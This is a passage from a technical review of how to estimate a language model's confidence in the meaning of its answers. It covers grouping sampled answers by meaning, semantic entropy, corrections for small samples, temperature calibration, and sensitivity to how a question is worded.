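Some of these rows are debatable. Someone could know of Seattle without knowing which state it is in, so "Seattle, WA" arguably has a different sense from "Seattle". The row for mutual entailment given the question assumes the judge may use the fact that Seattle is in Washington. If the judge may also use the fact that Seattle is the state's largest city, the confidence rises to 0.65. The definition of entailment doesn't specify how much background knowledge to allow.

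A looser criterion accepts more pairs of answers as having the same meaning, so its classes are larger, confidence is higher, and the function is further from one-to-one. In the last row, the function is constant for this question, and a constant function is calibrated for any model.

Some researchers use fairly loose criteria. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, told its judge to group answers that recommended the same drug or the same class of drug. That is sensible for deciding what kind of treatment a patient needs, but too loose for filling a prescription. *VISTA* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, told its judge to ignore differences in level of detail.

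The right criterion can also vary from sentence to sentence. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) compares "My chihuahua is sick" with "My dog is sick". In many settings these are close to equivalent, because "my" makes it clear which animal the speaker means. But replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in "I dislike chihuahuas" changes the meaning, because a person who dislikes chihuahuas may love other dogs.

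### Sorting by mutual entailment

Kuhn and colleagues sort a batch of answers as follows.

1. Put the first answer in a class of its own and make it the representative of that class.
2. Compare the next answer with the representative of each existing class, testing entailment in both directions.
3. If both directions hold for some class, add the answer to it. Otherwise, start a new class with this answer as the representative.
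4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no answers remain.

The experiments compared answers using DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Each text in the comparison was the question followed by one of the answers.

This example goes through the six answers in table order and assumes that the judge can use the fact that Seattle is in Washington, but not the fact that it is the largest city there. "Seattle" starts a class, and "Seattle, WA" and "The Space Needle is in Seattle" join it. "The largest city in Washington" fails the test against "Seattle" and starts a second class. "A city in Washington" follows from both representatives but entails neither, so it starts a third. "Tacoma" starts a fourth. The largest class has a probability of 0.55.

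This took 8 comparisons instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. The saving grows with the number of answers. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the procedure needs 9 comparisons instead of 45. The shortcut is safe only if the judge's verdicts are transitive, because the procedure compares a new answer with at most one member of each class.

The method is still widely used, for example by Li, Dai and Li (2026) in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. Some researchers have replaced the small classifier with a general-purpose language model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, where they used the entropy of the resulting classes to find arbitrary wrong answers. They asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards the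 other, according to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025).

### Sorting by an extracted short answer

Nakkiran and colleagues sorted full-sentence answers in two steps. First, they had Qwen3-14B reduce each answer to a short standard form. They instructed it to write "USA" as "United States of America" and "eight" as "8", to put complete dates in one format, and to keep only the most precise part of a location, so that "Seattle, Washington" became "Seattle". They also instructed it not to add missing information or correct wrong answers. Then, for questions outside mathematics, the same model judged whether pairs of short answers agreed, which catches remaining differences, such as that between "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".

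The extraction step should turn the first three of the six answers into "Seattle" and leave "The largest city in Washington" unchanged, because replacing it with "Seattle" would add information. The judge may then merge that answer with "Seattle" or keep it separate, so the confidence could be 0.65 or 0.55.

Extraction shortens each answer separately, so an answer's short form does not depend on the other answers the model generated. If a program then merges only identical short forms, the grouping is transitive. Extraction with exact matching is therefore a meaning function, because it assigns a meaning to any single string. A judge that compares pairs of answers sorts only the current batch, and it could group the same string with different answers in another batch.

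The drawback is that the extraction rules fix in advance which details are kept. Under the rule for locations, "Springfield, Illinois" and "Springfield, Missouri" would both become "Springfield". The judge in the second step could not undo this merge, because it would receive two identical answers. Keeping the state would avoid the problem but leave more variants for the judge to merge.

### Sorting by embeddings

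An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. We can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows, called their cosine similarity, measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. A program merges answers into one group when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

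*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.75 for answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The researchers chose an embedding model that works across languages, and native speakers helped set the threshold.

Embeddings also save computation. *HEDGE* (2025) explains that the embedding model processes each answer only once, and that comparing two lists of numbers takes very little computation. An entailment judge has to process every pair it compares. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses distances between embeddings instead of an entailment judge.

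However, similar texts can have different meanings. "It opened in 1962" and "It opened in 1963" differ by one digit, but at most one of them is right. A threshold low enough to merge long and short versions of the same answer may also merge conflicting answers. McCabe and colleagues also object that these methods substitute similarity for equivalence.

Similarity above a threshold is not transitive either. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. If one answer lies 40 degrees from a second, and the second lies 40 degrees from a third in the same direction, both pairs pass with a cosine of 0.77. The first and third answers are 80 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.17 and they fail.

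### When the verdicts are not transitive

A simple rule for comparing dates can break transitivity. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule that treats a missing month or day as a match for anything. The answer "2000" then matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but those two dates do not match each other. The same can happen with numbers that count as equal when they are close enough. When this happens, the answers cannot be sorted into classes so that two answers share a class exactly when they match.

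A language model can produce the same pattern by mistake. Suppose a judge sorts the six answers as before, except that it wrongly treats "Seattle, WA" and "A city in Washington" as equivalent, perhaps because both mention the state. It still correctly decides that "Seattle" and "A city in Washington" are not equivalent. With Kuhn and colleagues' procedure, the result then depends on which answer comes first.

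| Order of the answers | Largest class | Meaning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" first | The three Seattle answers | 0.55 |
| "Seattle, WA" first | The three Seattle answers and "A city in Washington" | 0.70 |
| "A city in Washington" first, then "Seattle, WA" | "Seattle" and "The Space Needle is in Seattle" | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same answers, probabilities and judge's verdicts. In the last row, the procedure groups "Seattle, WA" with "A city in Washington" before it reaches "Seattle", and it never moves "Seattle, WA" afterwards.

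Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not strictly transitive and that the classes might depend on the order in which answers are sorted. They found no noticeable problem in practice, because most of the cases they inspected were clear-cut. Later work often assumes transitivity. For example, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes it in the definition of sameness in its overview of sorting methods.

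One remedy is to process the answers in a fixed order. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answer and works down, comparing each answer with the most probable member of every class and choosing the best match. For the six answers, this gives 0.55 if the judge finds "Seattle, WA" closer to "Seattle" than to "A city in Washington". The result no longer depends on the order of sampling, but the judge's verdicts still contradict each other.

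*HEDGE* and *VISTA* instead link every pair that the judge accepts and put all answers connected by a chain of links into one class. The order then makes no difference, so chaining always gives 0.70 in the example, but one wrong link can join two large classes. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds an answer to a class if it matches any one member, which carries the same risk. It then runs a second program to split classes that have grown too large.

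Chejarla avoids the problem by taking one answer from the model and checking whether one or two others agree with it, without comparing the others with each other. This is enough to decide whether to trust that answer, but it does not give a distribution over all the meanings. Researchers who need the whole distribution can at least shuffle the answers, sort them again and report how much the confidence changes.

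### Vague answers

"Seattle" entails "A city in Washington", but the reverse does not hold, so the two-way test puts the vague answer in its own class. The two classes then split the probability, although both answers are true. "Tacoma" is the only answer that conflicts with "Seattle", and it has a probability of 0.20. But a reader might take a confidence of 0.55 in Seattle to mean that the model named other places 45% of the time.

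Accepting entailment in only one direction would be a worse problem. "Tacoma" also entails "A city in Washington", so the vague answer would match both cities. If the program chained matches, Seattle and Tacoma would count as the same answer. If it used representatives and the vague answer came first, both cities would join the vague answer's class.

Another option is to put vague answers in the residual class and report their probability separately. This keeps them from competing with specific answers, but someone has to decide how specific an answer must be for the question's purpose.

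### Long answers

Longer answers usually contain several claims, and two answers can share only some of them. Here are three possible answers to the same question.

- "It's in Seattle, and it was built for the 1962 World's Fair."
- "It's in Seattle, and it's 605 feet tall."
- "It's in Seattle. It was built for the 1962 World's Fair and is 605 feet tall."

The last answer entails each of the others, but no two answers entail each other. The two-way test therefore puts each answer in its own class, even though all three agree on the location. The more claims an answer contains, the less likely another answer is to contain exactly the same ones, so strict mutual entailment is almost a one-to-one function for long texts.

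Judges can also treat two long answers as different in meaning when they make the same claims. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the two-way test because they present the information in different orders.

Extracting the short answer "Seattle" works here because the question asks only for a location, but "Tell me about the Space Needle" has no single core answer to extract. *What and Whose Knowledge?* sorts individual claims instead of whole answers. In the example, the claim about Seattle appears in all three answers, and the claims about the fair and the height appear in two each. These frequencies add up to more than one because an answer can make several claims, so they are separate probabilities for each claim rather than a meaning distribution.

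Length limits can also affect how answers are sorted. In some of its experiments, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cut each pair of answers to a total of 100 tokens before judging entailment. That is plenty for short answers, but if two long answers differed only near the end, the cut would remove the difference.

### How often do the judges make mistakes?

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand for each of two question sets. Their classifier agreed with the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. At a temperature of 1.5, accuracy on 100 examples was only 61%. Many of those answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, so it was hard to tell what, if anything, they meant.

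McCabe and colleagues compared several methods on 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They generated 100 answers to each question with GPT-4o-mini, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person about whether two answers belonged together.

| Sorting method | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
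|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judging entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Small entailment classifier, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, merging distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, merging distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The last column covers questions for which the person put all 100 answers in one class, so every disagreement there is a wrong split. GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated about a fifth of the pairs, and the small classifier about a ninth. The classifier did well without seeing the question, even though this meant its inputs were not always full statements. The embedding results were sensitive to the merging distance when the answers had several meanings. No single distance suits every embedding model, because the models differ in how far apart they place texts.

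In a more recent audit, Lamb and colleagues found a higher accuracy, about 94%, for a language model sorting answers to short factual questions (*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, 2026). The most common error was splitting long refusals across different groups. This doesn't change the meaning confidence as long as the most common response is an actual answer.

Other checks have been less thorough. *Calibrated?* reports a manual inspection of 50 classes and leaves fuller validation by experts to future work. *Propaganda AI* (2025) reports a manual review that found no systematic sorting failures, but it gives no error rate.

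A judge's error rate on pairs can understate how often a whole batch is sorted wrongly. Suppose ten answers all have the same meaning, and the judge is right 95% of the time on each comparison, independently. Kuhn and colleagues' procedure puts all ten in one class only if nine comparisons in a row are right, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 63%. The average effect on confidence is smaller, because the first class still contains 9.55 answers on average, which gives a confidence of about 0.96 instead of 1. Real errors are not independent, since the judge may get an unusual wording wrong every time it appears, and identical answers are easy to match.

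### How one mistake changes the confidence

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* notes that a wrong split tends to lower the meaning confidence and a wrong merge tends to raise it. The size of the change depends on the probability of the misplaced answers. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.35, "Paris" 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25 and other strings a total of 0.10.

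| Sorting | Most probable meaning | Meaning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Paris | 0.55 |
| "It's Paris" wrongly split from "Paris" | Rome | 0.35 |
| "Rome" wrongly merged with the Paris answers | Paris and Rome together | 0.90 |

The wrong split lowers the confidence by 0.20 and changes the model's answer from right to wrong. The wrong merge raises the confidence by 0.35 and leaves a class with no clear meaning. An error among the rare answers would leave the confidence at 0.55, unless it moved some of them into the top class.

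Wrong merges are more dangerous than wrong splits when a program acts automatically on confident answers, because they can push a doubtful answer over the confidence threshold. Wrong splits mostly send good answers to a human reviewer unnecessarily. A developer of such a program should therefore prefer a judge that errs towards splitting, even if its overall accuracy is slightly lower.

A calibration test can also miss wrong merges. If a function wrongly puts "Rome" and "Paris" in the same class, and the same function sorts the reference answer, then "Rome" counts as correct whenever the reference is "Paris", which inflates accuracy along with confidence. To look for such errors, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* counts how often a single class contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that does not. This check cannot detect wrong splits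 or merges between two different wrong answers.

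## How are meaning probabilities estimated from a few samples?

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. No one can compute this sum exactly for a real model, because there are too many strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> strings of twenty tokens, and someone would have to decide what each of them means. Researchers instead generate a few answers to the same question, often ten, and group them by meaning. They then estimate the meaning distribution by counting the answers in each group or by adding up the probabilities of those answers.

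### Counting answers

If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the counting estimate for Paris is 0.70. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial services that hide token probabilities. At temperature 1 and without filtering, the estimate for any particular meaning is unbiased, which means that its average over many batches approaches the true probability.

A single batch can still be far off. For a meaning with probability *p* and *n* samples, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is

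$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

so halving it takes four times as many samples.

| | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for a meaning with probability 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Chance of missing a meaning with probability 0.05 | 60% | 8% |
| Average share of the most common meaning, when two meanings have probability 0.50 each | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The last row shows that the largest share tends to overstate the largest probability. The two meanings are equally probable, but one usually gets more of the samples by chance, and its share becomes the estimate of the meaning confidence.

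This can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose that on every question a model gives one meaning a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40, and that each is right at that rate. With ten samples per question, the most common meaning has an average share of 0.65 but is right only 55% of the time, because it is sometimes the less probable meaning. With 50 samples, the figures are about 0.60 and 58%. Calibration errors from studies with different numbers of samples are therefore not directly comparable.

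Under a one-to-one function, counting samples gives poor probability estimates for long answers. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally probable ways to answer a question. Ten samples will all be different 96% of the time, and each sampled string then gets an estimate of 0.10 when its true probability is 0.001. The estimates are the same whether the 1,000 strings are wordings of one answer or 1,000 conflicting answers. A many-to-one function can distinguish these cases, because in the first case all ten samples fall into one class. String confidence for long answers has to be computed from the token probabilities instead.

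### Adding string probabilities

When token probabilities are available, a researcher can use them instead of counts. Suppose a batch of answers about the capital of France includes "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", with the probabilities of 0.45, 0.16 and 0.20 from before. The answer Paris then has a probability of at least 0.81, however often each string appeared. To get a distribution, the researcher divides the total probability of the different strings in each class by the total for all the different strings in the batch. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, define class probabilities this way, but then adjust the string probabilities based on their estimate of how uncertain each one is.

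Adding the probabilities of the different sampled strings works well when a few strings have most of the probability, but it fails when a meaning has many rare wordings. Suppose meaning A has 600 wordings with a probability of 0.001 each, and meaning B has a single wording with a probability of 0.40. A typical batch of ten samples contains six different wordings of A and four copies of B. Counting the samples gives A its true probability of 0.60. Adding the string probabilities gives B 0.40 but A only 0.006, because the sum leaves out A's other 594 wordings. After normalization, the estimate for A is only about 0.01.

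A repeated string should enter the sum only once. If B entered four times, its probability would affect the sum through both its frequency and its weight.

### Dividing by length

Many researchers divide each string's log-probability by its length, which is equivalent to replacing the string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Lamb and colleagues add these means over the sampled answers in each class, then rescale the totals to sum to one. They trace the method to Kuhn and colleagues and to Farquhar and colleagues.

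The table applies each method to the typical batch above, where the true probability of A is 0.60. It assumes that B is two tokens long.

| Method | Estimate for A |
|---|---|
| Counting | 0.60 |
| Adding string probabilities | 0.01 |
| Adding length-normalised scores, if A's wordings have 10 tokens | 0.54 |
| Adding length-normalised scores, if A's wordings have 20 tokens | 0.63 |

Dividing by length avoids the near-zero estimate. But the last two rows differ even though every string has the same probability in both, so the scores cannot be estimating the meaning distribution. Taking more samples does not help. As the number of samples grows, the estimate for a meaning *m* approaches

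$$\frac{\sum_{s \,:\, f(x,s)=m} P(s \mid x)\,P(s \mid x)^{1/|s|}}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\,P(s \mid x)^{1/|s|}}$$

where |*s*| is the number of tokens in *s*. This equals the probability of *m* only if the average score of answers that mean *m* is the same as the average over all answers. The scores may still rank answers well, but nothing in their construction makes them probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

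Putting the estimated probabilities into the entropy formula gives an estimate of semantic entropy, the entropy of the meaning distribution. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 to detect wrong answers. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, grouped those that entailed each other, and computed the entropy from the strings' probabilities. They generated a separate answer by always choosing the most probable token, and tested whether entropy was higher on questions where that answer was wrong.

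Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2024. They sampled at temperature 1 and added discrete semantic entropy, which counts samples, for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. They made some tests harder by removing the passages that contained the answers. Both versions tracked the rate of wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues later found that the two versions give nearly the same class probabilities on average, so access to token probabilities added little.

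Entropy estimates from ten samples are usually too low. If a model's answers have 20 equally probable meanings, the true entropy is 3.00 nats, but ten samples can contain at most ten meanings, so the counting estimate cannot exceed 2.30. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from small samples with estimates based on 100 answers and their probabilities, and found that the small-sample estimates were too low, as expected.

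### Correcting for unseen meanings

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a small catch. A standard solution is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the total probability of everything unseen as

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species, or here meanings, that appear exactly once. To see why, set aside one of the *n* answers at random. The chance that its meaning does not appear among the others is exactly *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

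Suppose ten answers fall into classes of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three meanings appear only once, so the estimated total probability of unseen meanings is 3/10, or 0.30. The statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen use this estimate to correct the entropy in two steps. First, they multiply each observed share by 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for unseen meanings. Then they divide each meaning's term in the entropy formula by the probability that a meaning with that adjusted share would appear in the sample. This gives rare meanings more weight to account for those the sample missed. In this example, the entropy estimate rises from 1.36 to 1.81 nats.

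The correction is meant for entropy, not for the probability of a given meaning. The share of a meaning chosen in advance is already right on average, so lowering the top meaning's share from 0.50 to 0.35 because of this correction alone would be a mistake.

The Good–Turing estimate also fails at the extremes. If all ten answers differ in meaning, it gives the unseen meanings a probability of 1, and Chao and Shen's formula becomes undefined. If no meaning appears exactly once, it gives them a probability of 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second count of the meanings, based on how strongly each pair of answers entail each other. Their method had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, but the remaining error was often large. For Llama 3.1 on a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 with plain counting to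 0.80.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, start by guessing the total probability of meanings that don't appear in the sample. They shrink the observed shares to make room for this probability and spread it evenly over an estimated number of unseen meanings. They then calculate how much probability a sample of that size would be expected to miss under the resulting distribution, and adjust the guess until the two numbers match. In simulations with ten samples and more than ten equally probable categories, this reduced the typical error in entropy from 1.39 to 0.49. The method also had the lowest error for each of the other seven kinds of distribution they tested when there were more categories than samples.

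Better estimates do not necessarily find more wrong answers. McCabe and Huang compared methods on five language models and six datasets. Five corrected entropy estimators, including their own, had higher overall AUROCs than both standard versions of semantic entropy, but differed from each other by less than 0.001. The count based on strength of entailment, which does not estimate entropy, performed best.

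Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, also found that estimating the number of meanings more accurately did not always improve detection of wrong answers. They compared estimates from small samples with the number of meanings found in 100 samples. A plain count was off by 3.65 meanings on average with ten samples and by 1.54 with 50. Their own estimator reduced these errors to 3.01 and 1.14. The true errors are probably larger, because the 100-sample reference misses very rare meanings. With ten samples, however, plain entropy had a higher average AUROC for detecting wrong answers than their estimator (0.705 against 0.694).

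### How well does semantic entropy find wrong answers?

In recent comparisons, semantic entropy is useful but not outstanding. Li and colleagues tested the counting version with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. McCabe and colleagues found that both versions of semantic entropy ranked below the entailment-based count and below a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity.

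One weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. When Li and colleagues had Llama 3 answer questions from SQuAD ten times each, about 12% of its wrong answers were identical in all ten samples. These answers have zero semantic entropy, as does a correct answer that the model always gives. No correction for unseen meanings can help, because nothing in the sample suggests that any are missing.

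Li and colleagues responded by training the models to word their answers in more varied ways. The training examples varied only in wording, but the models' wrong answers also became more varied in meaning. Using their two training methods together raised AUROC for all nine pairings of model and dataset, in the best case from 0.73 to 0.84. This makes errors easier to detect by changing the meaning distribution, not by measuring the original one more accurately.

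Semantic entropy is hard to compare with rival methods in general because studies use different models, prompts and sampling settings. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detection methods, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets under common settings. They found that each method's performance depended on both the task and the model. Methods that use a model's internal activity had the highest potential but were not reliably better.

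### Seven measures of confidence

Most of these studies measure only discrimination, but Lamb and colleagues also measured calibration. They compared seven ways of computing a confidence from a batch of answers grouped by meaning. Each method gives every class a score, then rescales the scores to sum to one.

The table shows the result of each measure for an invented batch of ten answers. Nine share one meaning and each have a length-normalised score of 0.7, while the tenth has a different meaning and a score of 0.8. Two of the measures have an adjustable parameter α, set here to 0.5.

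| Measure | Score of a class | Confidence in the majority meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Number of answers | 0.90 |
| Likelihood-based | Sum of the answers' scores | 0.89 |
| Mean likelihood | Average of the answers' scores | 0.47 |
| Bayesian | Share of answers × product of their scores | 0.31 |
| Tempered Bayesian | The Bayesian score to the power 1/α | 0.17 |
| Internal consistency | Sum of scores × *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* is the entropy of the scores within the class | 0.47 |
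| Gibbs | Share of answers × product of scores to the power α | 0.67 |

Only the first is an estimate of the meaning distribution. Averaging ignores how many answers agree, and multiplying lowers the score as more answers agree, because each one adds another factor below 1. Under four of the measures, the lone answer scores highest. The effect is much weaker when the scores are close to 1, as they can be for short answers. It may still explain why Lamb and colleagues found lower accuracy on one dataset when they used the Bayesian and Gibbs measures to choose the answer.

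The internal consistency measure also seems to work against its purpose. Lamb and colleagues intended it to penalise classes whose answers have very different likelihoods, but entropy is highest when the likelihoods are equal. Classes whose answers are equally likely therefore receive the largest penalty, and the score reduces to the average.

### The effect of fitting one temperature

Lamb and colleagues tested instruction-trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real queries to Google) and SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. For each model and dataset, they fitted a single temperature on about 60,000 questions with known answers to improve the model's predictions of the tokens in those answers. They then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 new questions at that temperature.

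They compared this with fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5 and with two more flexible methods. Platt scaling learns a separate multiplier and offset for every token in the model's vocabulary. Adaptive temperature scaling adds a small neural network that sets the temperature at each position in the text.

These are the calibration errors for the empirical measure, calculated with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) in which every bin contains the same number of answers.

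| Model and questions | Fitted temperature | Error at 1 | Error at 0.5 | Error at fitted temperature | Platt | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
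| Qwen, Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the fitted temperature gave the lowest error in five of six cases and nearly tied in the sixth. All the fitted temperatures were above 1, which suggests that the models' probabilities were too sharp, as expected after instruction training. On SQuAD, where the models were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated, fitting the temperature made calibration slightly worse.

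The paper may have switched the labels of its two fixed temperatures, 1 and 0.5. The reported errors are mostly much smaller at 0.5, but if the probabilities are too sharp at 1, lowering the temperature should make calibration worse. For Mistral on TriviaQA, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.18 reportedly cuts the error from 0.175 to 0.064, almost the same error as at 0.5. If the labels were switched, fitting still helps on these two datasets, but the improvement over temperature 1 is smaller than the table suggests.

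Fitting the temperature usually improved discrimination too. For Qwen, compared with the better fixed temperature, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.78 on SQuAD, from 0.83 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, and from 0.75 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. In some cases discrimination got worse. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of the empirical confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

Temperature can affect the ranking because it changes which answers the model generates. A wrong answer that appeared in all ten samples at a low temperature may appear in only some of them at a higher one, while a well-known fact still appears in every sample. The resulting confidence estimates the meaning distribution at the fitted temperature, not at temperature 1.

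The choice of final answer also affected the results. Earlier studies generated it separately, so the answer tested for correctness might not be among those used to compute the entropy. Lamb and colleagues took the final answer from the most probable class. With the fitted temperature and the empirical measure, this raised Qwen's AUROC on SQuAD from 0.71 to 0.78. Their test was somewhat lenient, since they drew up to four answers from the class and counted the class as correct if any of them matched the reference.

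They also varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions. Calibration improved up to about ten samples and little after that, while discrimination hardly changed. Sampling error would produce this pattern, since noise can inflate the largest share on most questions yet leave the ranking of questions by that share largely intact.

### Why did the simplest method do best?

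Lamb and colleagues argue that a single temperature works because it is so inflexible. Most tokens in an answer are function words, punctuation and other filler. A flexible method can greatly improve its predictions by adjusting to these tokens without making the confidence in the meaning more accurate. In their experiments, adaptive scaling often reached almost zero loss on the training questions but was worse calibrated over meanings on new ones. A single temperature applies to the whole answer, so it cannot treat filler separately. It also never changes which token is most probable, whereas Platt scaling can.

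The training losses show that adaptive scaling overfitted, but not that filler was the cause. Testing that would require fitting the methods only on the tokens that carry the answer. Like a single temperature, adaptive scaling preserves the ranking of the tokens at each position, so the ranking cannot explain the difference between the two methods. The comparison with Platt scaling may also be unfair, because Lamb and colleagues trained it with steps a tenth as large as those for the single temperature. Its errors are often close to those of one of the fixed temperatures, so it may have barely moved from its starting point.

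The best temperature also depends on the questions. For Llama, it was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, although both consist of factual questions without a supporting passage. Lamb and colleagues recommend fitting the temperature again for each new task, which requires questions from that task with known answers.

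## What should be done when rewording the question changes the answer?

The estimates so far all describe a model's answers to one wording of a question. Asking for the same information in different words might give different probabilities. A common remedy is to ask the question in several ways and average the results. Averaging often helps to find wrong answers, but the average is not always a better probability than the one from a single wording.

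### Question paraphrases and answer paraphrases

A many-to-one meaning function merges answer paraphrases, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", by adding up their probabilities. Those probabilities still depend on how the question is worded, so the result can differ between question paraphrases, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city serves as France's capital?" If the second wording makes "Rome" more probable, merging "Paris" with "It's Paris" does not undo the change.

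Merging removes some apparent sensitivity to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the listed options on a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the meaning of the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. But when people checked the answers to 300 questions from six datasets, correctness still changed with the template on 27% of them.

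Those templates varied the instructions and format around each question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves and tested 13 models, always taking the most probable token. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But GPT-4.1's answers to the same question received conflicting grades across wordings for 30% of the questions in SimpleQA and 15% of those in GSM8K. For the least stable model on each dataset, this happened on about 47% of questions.

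These figures don't show how far the probabilities moved. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the most probable answer, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 may leave it the same.

### The averaged meaning distribution

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* be different wordings of a question, with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>* that add up to one. The averaged meaning distribution is

$$\bar P(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,P(m \mid x_i)$$

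Suppose a model gives Paris probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 under three equally weighted wordings, and otherwise answers Rome.

| Wording | Paris | Rome | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| Averaged distribution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.673 |

The entropies within the three wordings average 0.536 nats, but the averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.673. The difference of 0.137 nats, about a fifth of the total, comes from the wording. In general,

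$$H(M) = H(M \mid W) + I(M;W)$$

where *W* is the wording, *H*(*M* | *W*) is the average entropy within a wording, and *I*(*M*; *W*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer's meaning. The averaged distribution alone does not reveal this split. A model that gave Paris 0.6 under all three wordings would have the same average, but none of its entropy would come from the wording.

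Estimating the split takes many answers per wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so disagreement between wordings is partly due to chance. If a researcher draws two answers under each of three wordings from the model that always gives Paris a probability of 0.6, the estimated wording part will average about 0.25 nats, although its true value is zero.

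### Six answers from one wording or from six

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging over paraphrases of a question to find a model's "true response distribution" for the question's meaning. It assumes that all *n* wordings are equally likely, so each gets a weight of 1/*n*. It then uses a theorem from ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages, to show that sampling the wordings equally often converges to this average. The theorem does not show that equal weights are right, or that the average is what the model "really" predicts.

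The main experiment compared sampling one answer to each of six paraphrases with sampling six answers to a single randomly chosen paraphrase. It used the first 1,000 questions from the validation sets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with five runs of each test.

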